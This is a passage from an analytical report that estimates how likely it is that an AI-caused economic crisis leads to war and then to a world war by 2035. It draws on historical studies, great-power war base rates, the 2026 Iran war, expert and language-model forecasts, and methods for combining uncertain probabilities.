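Wars cause slumps, so many wars and slumps would occur close together even if no slump had ever caused a war. Federle and colleagues estimate that an average war reduces output by almost 10% in the country where it is fought and raises prices there by about 20%. Output also falls by about 2% in countries that trade heavily with that country.

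The order of events helps separate cause from effect. Countries' growth was usually steady before wars between states and fell sharply once the fighting started, but it was already weak before civil and colonial wars.

The order of events can also mislead. Investors who see a war coming may stop investing, which slows the economy before the war starts. Leaders may also go to war because they expect a decline that hasn't shown up in the figures yet. In 1914, Germany's leaders worried that they were losing an arms race because they couldn't raise as much money as Britain, France and Russia. No measure of past growth would have picked this up. Federle and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out wars driven by an expected decline, which are the wars Fearon's argument predicts.

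### From the Great Depression to the Second World War

Most people who find the second link convincing are probably thinking of the 1930s. The Nazi Party won less than 3% of the vote in 1928, 18% in 1930 and almost 40% in July 1932, while German unemployment rose from 1.4 million to 5.6 million. Did the slump bring Hitler to power?

Two studies test this by comparing places within Germany. *Financial crises and political radicalization* (Doerr, Gissler and colleagues, 2021) examines the July 1931 failure of Danatbank, the country's second-largest bank. Incomes fell by 14% on average, and by 7.8 percentage points more in towns that depended on the bank. Its failure raised the Nazi vote by as much as 2.9 percentage points between 1930 and July 1932, about 15% of the party's average gain. These towns had not favored the Nazis more than others in earlier elections, so the bank's failure is a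 plausible cause.

In towns with a history of anti-Semitism, the effect was about 6 points. Nazi propaganda blamed the crisis on Jewish bankers, and Danatbank's best-known manager, Jakob Goldschmidt, was Jewish. The failure of Dresdner Bank, another large bank, did similar economic damage but increased the Nazi vote much less. Hardship seems to have helped the Nazis most where people were ready to believe the Nazi explanation for it.

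*Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) examines the spending cuts and tax increases that Chancellor Heinrich Brüning imposed by emergency decree between 1930 and 1932. It uses results from four elections in about a thousand districts and a hundred cities. Where austerity was one standard deviation harsher, the Nazi vote was a quarter to a half of a standard deviation higher. The pattern also held between neighboring districts on opposite sides of a state border, which had similar economies but different budgets. Where governments cut health spending more, death rates were higher and support for the Nazis rose more.

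Germany's unemployed mostly voted for the Communists or Social Democrats, while the Nazis did better among people who still had something to lose. Unemployment was also very high in the United States, but American voters didn't turn to extremists.

Both studies explain why the Nazis did better in some places than in others, but they can't show how well the party would have done in a Germany without a depression. With 6 points less of the vote everywhere, the Nazis would still have come first in July 1932, because the Social Democrats got less than 22%. But it is hard to see how a party with less than 3% could have become the largest within four years in a healthy economy.

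The Nazis' electoral success did not make war certain. They lost ground in the election of November 1932, and President Hindenburg could have refused to appoint Hitler as chancellor the following January. Hitler then had to destroy German democracy and rebuild the army. Britain and France let him send troops into the Rhineland in 1936 and take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938. In August 1939 the Soviet Union signed a pact with him that cleared the way for the invasion of Poland. Different decisions at several of these points might have prevented the war or made it much smaller.

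By 1939 Germany had almost no unemployment, so Hitler wasn't distracting voters from a slump. The other three mechanisms fit better. A radical party had taken power. Germany was short of raw materials and had little to gain from continuing the arms race in peacetime, which gave it a reason to fight early. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 after American sanctions restricted its oil supply.

The First World War had also helped to cause the slump. Reparations from the war strained German finances, and quarrels between France and Germany over them blocked international help for the German central bank in 1931. Hostility between governments thus worsened the banking crisis and also made another war more likely. Because of this common cause, anyone who treats the 1930s as proof of what a slump does by itself will overestimate the link from economic crisis to war.

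The path through Hitler was also slow. Eight years passed between the failure of Danatbank and the invasion of Poland, so a crisis that led to war at the same pace would have to begin by 2027 to cause one by the end of 2035. But other wars followed the Depression much sooner. Federle and colleagues include two of them, Japan's invasion of Manchuria in 1931 and Italy's invasion of Ethiopia in 1935, in their six. In each case, an expansionist government attacked a much weaker country.

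### Slumps that didn't end in war

In May 2020, as the world economy was shrinking rapidly, the political scientist Stephen Walt concluded in *Will a Global Depression Trigger Another World War?* (Walt, 2020) that the pandemic probably wouldn't lead to war. The United States has had 40 or more recessions and fought about 20 wars against other states, and most of those wars were unrelated to the economy. Walt argues that leaders go to war when they expect a quick victory with limited losses, whatever the state of the economy, and that they usually do it for security. A government that wants to revive its economy has much easier ways, such as building roads or sending people money.

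Walt also cites Barry Posen, another political scientist, who argued that the pandemic might even promote peace. It was hurting all the major powers, so none of them had an unusual opportunity to attack. It also made governments pessimistic, which could make them less likely to start wars because wars often come from overconfidence.

The count of recessions is less persuasive than it sounds, because most of the 40 were far milder than the crisis in the first link, and the United States has been safer from its neighbors than most countries. Walt also makes two exceptions. A country in serious trouble may attack if it can grab something valuable at once, as Iraq did in 1990. Its economy was in terrible shape after a long war with Iran, it owed Kuwait a lot of money, and Kuwait was rich in oil and easy to conquer. (Federle and colleagues don't include this war in their six, so their count may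 be too low.) A long depression could also make war more likely by strengthening xenophobic movements and trade barriers, as in the 1930s.

Walt also wrote that it was "hardly the time" for Russia to try to take more of Ukraine. Russia invaded less than two years later. The invasion isn't good evidence that the 2020 slump caused a war, since Russia had seized Crimea in 2014 and its stated aims had little to do with the economy. But someone could easily claim in hindsight that the slump caused it.

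The financial crisis of 2008 is the best recent test, because it was deep and hit many large economies at once. No great powers fought each other in the years that followed. From 2008 to 2023, the invasion of Ukraine was the only new conflict between states that reached 1,000 battle deaths in a year, and it began more than 13 years after the crisis. The Soviet Union also suffered an economic collapse. It was a declining great power with good reason to fear the future, yet it gave up its empire without attacking its rivals, and most of the fighting that followed was inside or between its former republics.

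Governments handled the 2008 crisis much better than the one in 1931, rescuing banks and mostly avoiding a trade war. Monteiro and Debs argue that institutions such as the World Trade Organization help keep the peace by discouraging powerful countries from shutting weaker ones out of their markets. That protection looks weaker after President Trump's worldwide tariff. An assessor who thinks an AI-caused crisis would be more like 1931 than 2008 should give the second link a higher probability.

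### How likely is the second link?

The estimate should measure how much the crisis would add to the risk of war. One way to get it is to start with the number of wars expected without the crisis and then estimate the increase. If the crisis comes around 2030 and leaves five years for a war to start, a reasonable guess for the starting number, based on recent decades, is one new war between states. The increases below are judgments.

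| Increase caused by the crisis | Extra wars expected | Chance of at least one extra war |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 5% |
| 15% | 0.15 | 14% |
| 40% | 0.40 | 33% |

The first row is based on the failure to find any effect of slowdowns on full wars. The last row assumes that a slump raises the risk of war by the same proportion as it raised the risk of disputes under leaders who could run again, which was about 40% (0.4 points on top of 1%). The middle row is higher than the studies of full wars suggest, because those studies mostly cover ordinary downturns and this crisis would be one of the worst in a century.

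A middle estimate of about 15% seems reasonable for this link, within a range of 5% to 33%. History weakly supports the upper half of that range. The slump of the 1930s probably helped to cause wars, but the one in 2008 did not. One out of two would suggest 50%, but two cases are far too few to rely on, and conquest was a more normal policy in the 1930s than it is today. The estimate should be lower for a crisis that begins in 2033 or later.

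Most of that 15% comes from wars between small states, or between a large state and a much weaker one. Of the six wars that Federle and colleagues link to short-term economic trouble, only the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 involved several great powers, and they fought on the same side.

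## Testing the third link, from a war to a world war

The third link of the running example requires at least three permanent members of the Security Council to fight, with members on both sides and fighting in at least two regions. Great powers last fought each other directly in Korea, where Chinese troops fought American, British and French troops from 1950 to 1953. That wasn't a world war, because the fighting stayed in Korea.

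Today's five permanent members of the UN Security Council work as a list of great powers only for future wars. All five fought on the same side in the Second World War, so for past wars an assessor has to use the great powers of the time, which in that war included Germany and Japan.

### How often great powers fight

Over the past few centuries, great-power wars have broken out about twice a century, or with roughly a 2% chance each year. In 2022 Stephen Clare, a researcher who studies great-power conflict, used this rate to ask how surprising the long peace after 1945 was. If the rate had stayed at 2% a year, the peace would have been lucky but not astonishing, since the chance of 77 years without such a war would be 0.98⁷⁷, or 21%. Counting only from the end of the Korean War gives 25%.

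A 2% annual chance of a direct war between great powers gives a 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%, chance over ten years. This is the wrong number for the third link because it covers such wars from any cause, including a war between just two powers in one place. It is also the chance of such a war starting from peace, whereas the third link assumes that a war is already under way.

A better starting point is the share of wars that become world wars. Wars between states have begun about once every two years, or 50 per century, so two great-power wars per century would be 4% of the total. World wars are rarer: there have been two since 1870, a little under 3% of the roughly 75 wars implied by the count of motives in Federle and colleagues' study. Since 1945 there have been about 40 wars between states and no world war. The formula 1/(*n* + 2), which gave Donald Trump a 10–12% chance after six to eight similar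 candidates had failed, gives the next war about a 2.4% chance of becoming a world war.

These figures roughly agree, but they average over very different wars, and their usefulness depends on whether the world before 1945 is a good guide to the world now.

### Has the risk fallen since 1945?

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller argued in his book *Only the Dead* that war has not been in long-term decline. He counted how often pairs of countries that could plausibly fight, such as neighbors, had clashes in which both sides used force. By this measure, the Cold War was more violent than any other period since the early 19th century except the world wars. The rate fell around the end of the Cold War, but only to about its level in the late 1800s.

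There are two problems with using this as evidence against a great-power peace. First, great-power wars are such a small share of all conflicts that they could have become much rarer without changing the overall rate. Second, as the researcher Ben Garfinkel pointed out, the standard dataset includes only 23 states in 1816, nearly all of them European, because it counts only states that had senior-level diplomatic relations with Britain and France. Another dataset includes 135. Europe was unusually peaceful just after the Napoleonic Wars, so Braumoeller was partly comparing Europe at a calm time with the whole world later, which would hide a decline.

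People who think the risk has fallen permanently usually point to nuclear weapons, trade, international institutions and democracy. Democracy can't explain why the Cold War never became a direct war between the superpowers, since the Soviet Union wasn't a democracy. Nuclear weapons matter most for the third link because they seem to make escalation less likely. Studies find that two nuclear-armed states still get into crises and small clashes with each other, but these rarely grow into wars, though India and Pakistan fought a small war in 1999. So the number of wars that start could stay the same while fewer of them become world wars.

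Clare gave some weight to both views. For the second, he assumed the annual risk had fallen by 80%. The table reconstructs his calculation and adds a row for ten years.

| | Constant risk | Lasting decline |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a great-power war each year | 2% | 0.4% |
| Clare's belief in each view, leaving aside the long peace | 65% | 35% |
| Chance of 77 peaceful years | 21% | 73% |
| His belief after taking the peace into account | 35% | 65% |
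| Chance of a war in the next 77 years | 79% | 27% |
| Chance of a war in the next ten years | 18% | 4% |

Weighting the last two rows by the updated beliefs gives a 45% chance of a great-power war by the end of the century, which is Clare's published estimate, and about 9% over ten years. Accounting for the peace therefore halves the simple ten-year figure.

The result doesn't depend heavily on Clare's starting beliefs. Starting with 80% for constant risk raises his estimate for the century to 55%, and starting with 40% lowers it to 35%. But Clare admits that he can't easily say what he would have believed without knowing about the peace. People developed many of the arguments for a lasting decline to explain the peace, so anyone who finds those arguments convincing and then updates on the peace may be counting the same evidence twice. Five members of the forecasting group Samotsvety later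 reviewed his numbers and put the chance for the century at 23.5%.

### Why a few wars grow so large

No adult is ten times as tall as another, but the largest wars kill thousands of times as many soldiers as the typical one. War deaths follow a *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which extreme values are rare but much more common than they would be on a bell curve. Researchers often describe it with a *power law*. Braumoeller's estimates come close to this one, for wars that have reached 1,000 battle deaths:

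chance of at least *x* battle deaths = (1,000 / *x*)^0.5.

| Battle deaths | Chance that a war gets this far |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 32% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 million | 3% |
| 10 million (about the toll of the First World War) | 1% |

Under this rule, a war has no typical size at which it stops. A war that has just passed 1,000 deaths has a 32% chance of growing tenfold, and so does one that has just passed 100,000. The chance that a war reaches 10 million deaths therefore rises from 1% when it passes 1,000 deaths to 10% once it has killed 100,000 soldiers.

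Clare combined a curve of this kind with the rate at which wars start and estimated about an 8% chance, before 2100, of a war with twice the battle deaths of the Second World War. He put the chance of a war at least as bad as the Second World War at roughly 10%. The Samotsvety forecasters put it at 25%, slightly higher than their figure for any great-power war. Both of their estimates can be right only if a war between lesser powers could be that deadly, and they said they weren't sure whether the question allowed for that.

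The biggest wars provide the least data for fitting such curves. Published studies disagree about how steep the curve is, and their estimates imply a chance of about 0.1% to 4% that a war with 1,000 battle deaths will reach 10 million. Aaron Clauset and two colleagues found that other distributions, some with thinner tails, fit the same wars about as well. Claudio Cioffi-Revilla and Manus Midlarsky compared a curve fitted to all the wars in the standard dataset with one fitted to the deadliest tenth, which contained only 13 wars. The two curves differed significantly, which shouldn't happen with a true power law. Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky argued that enormous wars are rarer than a power law predicts. They suggested that public pressure to stop grows as a war involves more of the population, and that enormous wars become too complicated to run.

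A curve also doesn't account for who is fighting. A war between China and India could grow larger than one between Belize and Guatemala, yet the rule above gives both the same odds. The curve also measures deaths, while the third link is about which countries join. Relative to the populations involved, the war between Iran and Iraq in the 1980s was one of the bloodiest of the past two centuries, but no great powers fought each other in it. So although heavy tails are a good reason not to dismiss a world war as unthinkable, they are a poor way to estimate how likely one is.

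### How a regional war draws in great powers

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* divides the path from a regional war to a great-power war into three steps: great powers become involved on opposite sides, their involvement creates pressure to escalate, and attempts to calm things down fail. The chance of a great-power war is the product of the chances of these steps, which the paper doesn't estimate. The last step deserves the most attention, because if the success rate of attempts to calm a dangerous crisis falls from 90% to 80%, the chance of war doubles.

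During the Cold War the superpowers backed opposite sides in dozens of conflicts and never went to war with each other, though some of these conflicts brought them close. In 1973, after Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, the United States raised the alert level of its forces. According to the paper, the superpowers avoided war through skillful and sometimes lucky management of a danger that was always high. Leaders had hours to decide, had built up ways of talking to each other, and understood which actions might bring a nuclear response. A superpower could also hold back the smaller ally it was arming.

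The evidence for "always high" is mixed. The paper cites 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American early-warning systems between 1977 and 1984, but those have more to do with accidental nuclear war than with regional conflicts. A more relevant study examined 58 cases in which a great power had committed itself to defending an ally. In 41% of them, the commitment failed to stop the adversary from escalating. The record of zero depends on counting only the United States and the Soviet Union. In Korea, a civil war drew in American and Chinese forces within months, and they fought each other for more than two years.

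Backing a smaller ally can also help keep a war from spreading, because it lets a great power pursue a limited aim while denying its involvement. Russia did this in eastern Ukraine from 2014. Its tension with NATO rose far more sharply in 2022, when it invaded openly.

A regional war could pull in great powers in several places today. Chinese vessels regularly confront Philippine ships near Second Thomas Shoal in the South China Sea, and the United States has a treaty to defend the Philippines. Some great powers now lean toward India and others toward Pakistan. At least six outside states have given material support in Sudan's civil war, and a planned Russian naval base there would put Russian and American ships close together in the Red Sea.

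According to the paper, AI matters mostly by weakening the restraints that keep a regional war from spreading. An autonomous weapon might mistake a great power's ship or aircraft for a target. Shared AI surveillance could tie a great power more closely to its ally's operations. Faked video could make it harder for governments to know what has happened, just when they have less time to find out. Regional wars also serve as testing grounds for military AI, which may speed up the arms race described earlier. But AI could also improve early warning and help governments communicate in a crisis. The paper concludes that AI is somewhat likely to make this kind of escalation more common, with more confidence in the direction of the effect than in its size, which may be small. That justifies raising an estimate only slightly.

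### The Iran war of 2026

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, by the American count, and Iran answered with missiles and drones against American bases in Bahrain, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates (Outlook India, *From Bases To Embassies*). Israel sent ground troops into Lebanon within days. By late July, Iran had struck 14 countries (Grinstein 2026, *Iran has struck 14 Middle Eastern nations since the war began*).

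By mid-June the war had killed thousands of people and cost hundreds of billions of dollars (Hussain, *No victory, no defeat*, 2026). On June 17 President Trump signed an agreement under which Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium and could sell its oil freely again. *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (Associated Press, 2026) called the oil concession major. The deal collapsed within weeks. Around the start of September the two sides fought more intensely than they had in months. American forces hit about 100 targets, Iran fired on Bahrain, Kuwait, Jordan and Iraqi Kurdistan, and oil prices jumped (The National, *Iran attacks Gulf neighbours as fighting with US expands*, 2026).

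After that, the fighting eased but did not end. In November, a former US ambassador called the situation a "virtual ceasefire" in ABP Live's *US-Iran War*, with the blocked Strait of Hormuz and Iran's nuclear program still unresolved. In early December, mediation had stalled and the two sides were still trading occasional strikes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran says war with U.S. remains volatile* (2026). The United States lost an F-16 fighter near the strait on December 4. Gulf News' *‘All negotiations with the US have ended up with war’* warns that such an incident could restart the war even if neither government wanted it.

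This was a large war, fought by a great power in a region that supplies much of the world's oil, and it spread to more than a dozen countries. It still fails the test for a world war, because no great power joined in on Iran's side. Russia, the most likely candidate, has been accused of giving Iran data for targeting American forces, but in October Vladimir Putin was offering to help settle the conflict (Gulf News' *Trump says no US strikes on Iran before midterms*). Sharing data would let Russia hurt the United States without fighting it, much as the great powers hurt each other through their allies in the Cold War.

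The number of countries under fire is a bad guide to how close a war is to becoming a world war. Most of the 14 countries were in range of Iran's missiles and had American bases or other links to Iran's enemies. A decision by Russia or China to join the war would have mattered more.

The case should hardly change the base rate. One more war without a world war takes the earlier estimate from 1 in 42 to 1 in 43, and this war isn't over. It also began without a global slump, whereas in the running example several major economies would already be in crisis. Their leaders might be more desperate than Russia's or China's were in 2026, or less able to afford a war.

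#### What language models expected

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, used the war's first days to test how AI models reason about a crisis whose outcome they can't already know. At 11 moments between February 27 and March 6, they gave five language models only the news published up to then and asked them questions, including whether the conflict would escalate into a global war. None of the models predicted a traditional third world war at any point.

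The models have been right so far, but this is weak evidence, because neither a model that put the chance of a world war at 1% nor one that put it at 30% would have predicted one. The models' definition of a global war also changed. At first, a war counted as global only if major powers fought each other directly. As the damage to shipping and energy supplies grew, several models began to describe a "globalized regional war" instead. Their accounts became more alarming, though no second great power had come any closer to fighting.

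The models were also weakest on the questions most like the third link. Li and colleagues scored the models' probabilities on 42 other questions, on a scale where perfect foresight scores 1 and always answering 50% scores 0.5. The average was 0.79 for questions about economic effects, such as gas prices, but 0.67 for questions about whether the war would cross new thresholds or draw in new countries. For the questions set on March 3, when nine countries were already involved, it was 0.55, barely better than always answering 50%. Answers were marked against what had happened within a week or two, so some marked wrong may just have been early.

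### What 447 experts said

*Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more worrying number. In late 2025, before the Iran war, the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, surveyed 447 specialists in strategy and forecasting. More than 40% expected another world war within ten years, which the survey described as a multifront conflict among great powers.

The 40% is the share of people who said yes, not the probability of a world war. Suppose everyone who thought a world war more likely than not said yes and everyone else said no. If all 447 had put the chance at 45%, none would have said yes. With 40% saying yes, the average estimate across all respondents could have been anywhere from 20% to 70%. It could be even lower if some people who said yes meant only that they could easily imagine such a war.

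The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* says that its respondents came from the organization's own network and that it aims to provoke thought about possible futures rather than predict them. About half of the respondents were American, and roughly three-quarters were over 50. People who work on strategic threats may know more about them than others do, but they also spend their days imagining how wars could start, and imagining an outcome tends to make it seem more likely.

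Their other answers are more useful. Of those who expected a world war, 43% thought it would probably start over Taiwan or in the East or South China Sea, 25% named Eastern Europe and 13% the Middle East. Only 22% of all respondents expected anyone to use a nuclear weapon in the same ten years, so at least some of those who expected a world war thought it would stay conventional. In each of the places they named, a great power has a claim or an ally to defend, so a war caused by a slump would be far more dangerous there than elsewhere.

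### How likely is the third link?

It therefore helps to group the wars a crisis might cause by who fights in them. All the numbers below are judgments. The shares reflect the earlier conclusion that most such wars would be between small states or between a large state and a much weaker one.

| Kind of war | Share of wars caused by the crisis | Chance of becoming a world war: low | Middle | High |
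|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between smaller states, with no great power committed to either | 60% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2% |
| A great power against a weaker state that no other great power will defend | 25% | 1% | 3% | 8% |
| A great power against another, or against a state that another has strong reasons to defend | 15% | 5% | 20% | 45% |
| **All wars caused by the crisis** | | **about 1%** | **about 4%** | **about 10%** |

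The middle estimate is slightly above the 2–3% suggested by history because a crisis bad enough to cause one war has probably also left governments poorer, more hostile and worse at cooperating, and AI may have weakened some of the restraints on escalation. Nuclear weapons and the short time left before the end of 2035 lower the estimate. The First World War drew in most of the great powers within about a week, but Japan had been at war with China for more than four years before it attacked the United States and connected the fighting in Asia to the war in Europe.

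Even the third row is well below 100%, because a war between two great powers doesn't by itself count as a world war. Under this definition, a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would become a world war only if Britain, France or Russia also fought and the fighting reached a second region. The probability would be higher for someone who counts any war between the United States and China as a world war.

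The six wars that Federle and colleagues linked to short-term economic trouble offer a rough check on the high estimate. None was a world war, although Japan's seizure of Manchuria was a step toward one. With no world wars in six cases, the same formula as before gives 12.5%. That is probably too high, because the formula starts from the assumption that a 90% chance of world war is as believable as a 2% chance, and six cases are too few to correct for that.

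Three of the middle estimate's four percentage points come from the 15% of wars in the third row. If a slump did lead to a war, the assessor would know within days which row the war belonged in, and should then use that row's figure instead of the 4% average.

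## Combining the estimates and checking the total

Multiplying the middle estimates for the three links puts the chance of the whole running example at about 0.03%, or 1 in 3,300.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes a severe economic crisis. | 2% | 5% | 13% |
| The crisis causes a war. | 5% | 15% | 33% |
| The war becomes a world war. | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| **Whole chain** | **0.001%** | **0.03%** | **0.43%** |

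The high result is more than 400 times the low one, although no single link's estimate has more than a tenfold range. To see which link affects the result most, an assessor can change one estimate at a time and keep the other two at their middle values.

| Link changed | Chain with the low value | Chain with the high value | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI to crisis | 0.012% | 0.078% | 6.5 |
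| Crisis to war | 0.010% | 0.066% | 6.6 |
| War to world war | 0.0075% | 0.075% | 10 |

The result depends most on the third link, though the other two matter almost as much. Most of the third link's risk comes from wars in which great powers have opposing stakes, so better evidence on whether a slump would cause that kind of war would improve the total estimate more than almost anything else.

### Why the mean can far exceed the median

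Multiplying only the middle values ignores the chance that some links are much more likely than their middle values suggest, so it is better to carry the whole range through the calculation. Suppose each link has a 25% chance of being at its low value, a 50% chance of being at its middle value and a 25% chance of being at its high value. If errors in the three links are unrelated, the average over all 27 combinations is 0.05%.

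The errors may well go together, since governments that handle a slump badly may also handle a war badly. If all three links are low, middle or high at the same time, the average is

0.25 × 0.001% + 0.5 × 0.03% + 0.25 × 0.43% = 0.12%.

In both cases the *median*, the value with half the probability on either side, is still about 0.03%. The mean is higher because the chain's probability can't fall more than 0.03 percentage points below the median but can rise 0.4 points above it. In the second calculation, nearly nine-tenths of the mean comes from the cases where every link's probability is high.

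For an event that will either happen or not, the mean is the probability to use. Imagine ten identical bags, nine with no red marbles and one with only red marbles. The median bag has no red marbles, but a marble drawn from a randomly chosen bag has a 10% chance of being red. The mean for the running example is between 0.05% and 0.12%, depending on how closely the errors are related, so 0.1% is a fair round figure.

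*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows how badly single values can mislead. Multiplying estimates of factors such as the share of planets with life often suggests that there are many alien civilizations, yet nobody has found signs of any. In the paper's simplest example, nine factors could each lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using 0.1 for each gives one civilization per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and practically no chance of an empty galaxy. Drawing the factors at random from the range instead gave an empty galaxy 21% of the time. The mean was still one per billion stars, but the median works out about 11 times lower. When each factor was drawn from published estimates, the mean was 53 million civilizations and the median was 100.

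*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, by Bates, used this method to estimate the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI and gave a headline figure of 1.6%. This is a geometric mean, which gives less weight to high values, and Rheingans-Yoo questioned whether it was the right average to use. Bates's results include a 7.6% chance that the risk is above 35%. Those cases alone add at least 0.076 × 35%, or 2.7%, to the ordinary mean, so 1.6% is too low as a probability of catastrophe. Bates also concludes that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. That can be true even though the mean is higher, and it is a good reason to look for evidence about whether we live in a low-risk or a high-risk world.

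### How much risk the crisis adds

If wars between states begin about once every two years, the chance that at least one begins in any five-year period is about 92%. At the slower rate of recent decades, roughly one war every five years, the chance is still 63%. A war will therefore probably begin within five years of an AI-caused crisis even if the crisis has no effect on the chance of war, so the war alone would not prove that the crisis caused it.

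What matters is the *added risk*, meaning how much the crisis raises the probability of a world war:

added risk = P(crisis) × [P(world war|crisis) − P(world war|no crisis)].

Suppose the crisis has a probability of 0.10, and the probability of a world war is 0.08 with the crisis and 0.05 without it. The probability that both happen is 0.10 × 0.08, or 0.8%. But the crisis raises the total probability of a world war by only 0.10 × (0.08 − 0.05), or 0.3 percentage points. The other 0.5 points are risk that would exist even without the crisis.

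The formula measures the crisis's effect only if the two worlds are otherwise alike. Before the slump of the 1930s, quarrels between governments made both a banking crisis and a war more likely. If AI-caused crises also tend to happen when governments are already hostile, the right comparison is with an equally hostile world that has no crisis. If the chance of a world war in that world is 7%, the crisis adds only 0.1 points. A slump could even reduce the risk of war if it made governments too pessimistic or too poor to fight.

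The running example's second link counts only wars that would not otherwise have happened, so the chain's 0.1% already leaves out coincidences. But it also leaves out the chance that a crisis helps an unrelated war to spread, for instance by distracting governments that would have mediated. If a crisis with a 5% chance of happening raised the risk of world war by one percentage point in this way, it would add 0.05 percentage points, half as much as the whole chain.

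### When the argument itself is wrong

A calculation gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the disaster and A for "the argument is sound", so that

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

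The chance of an error in a long argument can be much larger than the risk the argument estimates. One safety analysis took about 30 steps to conclude that the chance of a particle collider in New York State destroying the Earth was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers found a gap in this kind of safety argument. It counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be alive to observe the Earth's destruction.

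The running example has fewer steps, but they rest on much weaker evidence. Suppose the chain gives 0.1%, but there is a 10% chance that it is badly wrong, and the right figure would then be 10%. The total is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.09%,

or about 1.1%. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of error, so an assessor who spent a week refining the 0.1% would hardly change the answer.

Ord and colleagues look for errors in an argument's theory, model and calculations. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because the theory of his day didn't include radioactive heating. In 1954 an American nuclear test was about two to four times as powerful as predicted because the designers' model left out an important reaction. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft to a calculation error because one piece of software used imperial units and another was written for metric ones.

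The running example could fail in the same three ways. Past slumps may be a poor guide to one that AI causes, the chain leaves out the effect of a crisis on unrelated wars, and somebody may have multiplied the wrong numbers. A study that Ord and colleagues cite found mistakes in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from two leading journals, so a 10% chance of a serious flaw in a chain of judgments is not pessimistic.

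One objection is that an error could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is already tiny, almost any other value is higher. That is right, but it doesn't establish how much higher. If the probability of catastrophe given an error were 1% instead of 10%, the total would be 0.19%. They admit that this probability is usually the hardest to estimate, and here it largely determines the total.

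Independent arguments can reduce the problem. A later safety study of the Large Hadron Collider gave three separate reasons why black holes wouldn't destroy the Earth, so if one failed, the others might still hold. In the running example, the frequency of past world wars provides a similar independent check.

### Comparing the total with the base rate

The earlier estimate for a direct war between great powers, about 9% over ten years, comes to 8% by the end of 2035. Many such wars would involve only two powers or stay in one region. If half of them became world wars, the chance of a world war from any cause would be about 4%. The historical rate of two world wars since 1870 would give 11%, but there are reasons, including nuclear weapons, to think the risk has fallen.

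The chain's 0.1% is below the 4% for world war by any route, as it has to be. But it implies that only one world war in forty would start this way. Is that too few?

Working backward from the chance of a world war gives a higher estimate. One of the two past world wars had a slump among its causes, which suggests that 50% of world wars grow out of an economic crisis. The chance of a severe slump by 2035 is about 5% from AI and, going by past crises, about 13% from everything else, so AI would cause about 28% of severe slumps. Multiplying the 4% chance of a world war by 50% and by 28% gives about 0.6%, six times the forward estimate.

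When two estimates disagree like this, the assessor should first check that they describe the same event over the same period. These two don't quite match, because many slumps that led to world war as slowly as the one in the 1930s would miss the 2035 deadline. Halving the estimate to account for this gives 0.3%. The 50% is also uncertain, because it is based on two wars, and the second might have happened without the slump. Using 25% instead lowers the result to 0.14%, close to the forward estimate.

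Each correction needs a reason that the assessor would have accepted before seeing the gap, because it is easy to keep making corrections until the numbers match. The assessor should look equally hard for corrections in the other direction. For example, the forward estimate may be too low because it leaves out the effect of a crisis on unrelated wars. If the justified corrections don't close the gap, the assessor should report both figures, giving more weight to the base rate if the future is likely to resemble the past and to the forward estimate if AI changes the conditions that led to peace or war.

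The base rate also limits the allowance for error. If world war by any route has a 4% chance, the right figure for the running example can't be 10%, however wrong the chain is. A fallback of 2%, half of the total risk, is already generous. With a 10% chance of serious error, the combined estimate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2%, or about 0.3%. This is the best single estimate here for the running example, though someone could reasonably defend anything from about 0.03% to 1%. A 10% fallback would give 1.1%, but anyone who uses it must also believe that, if the chain is seriously wrong, the overall risk of world war is much higher than 4%.

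### How good are people at forecasts like this?

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scores forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Forecasters predicted which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, which borders would change. The table gives average *Brier scores*. A forecast's Brier score is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

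| | Nuclear powers | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases that changed within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Experts' average score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' average score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Experts' forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 23% | 24% |
| Other forecasters' forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 45% | 27% |

So expertise helped with nuclear weapons but not with borders, where accuracy also fell faster over time. Even so, both groups predicted border changes better than someone who knew the overall rate of change and gave every case that probability. This contradicts the view that forecasting politics decades ahead is impossible.

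The running example is probably closer to the border questions. A nuclear program takes years and leaves traces that experts can study, while borders often change because several governments make decisions in a crisis. The study was also small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which forecasters had a fair chance.

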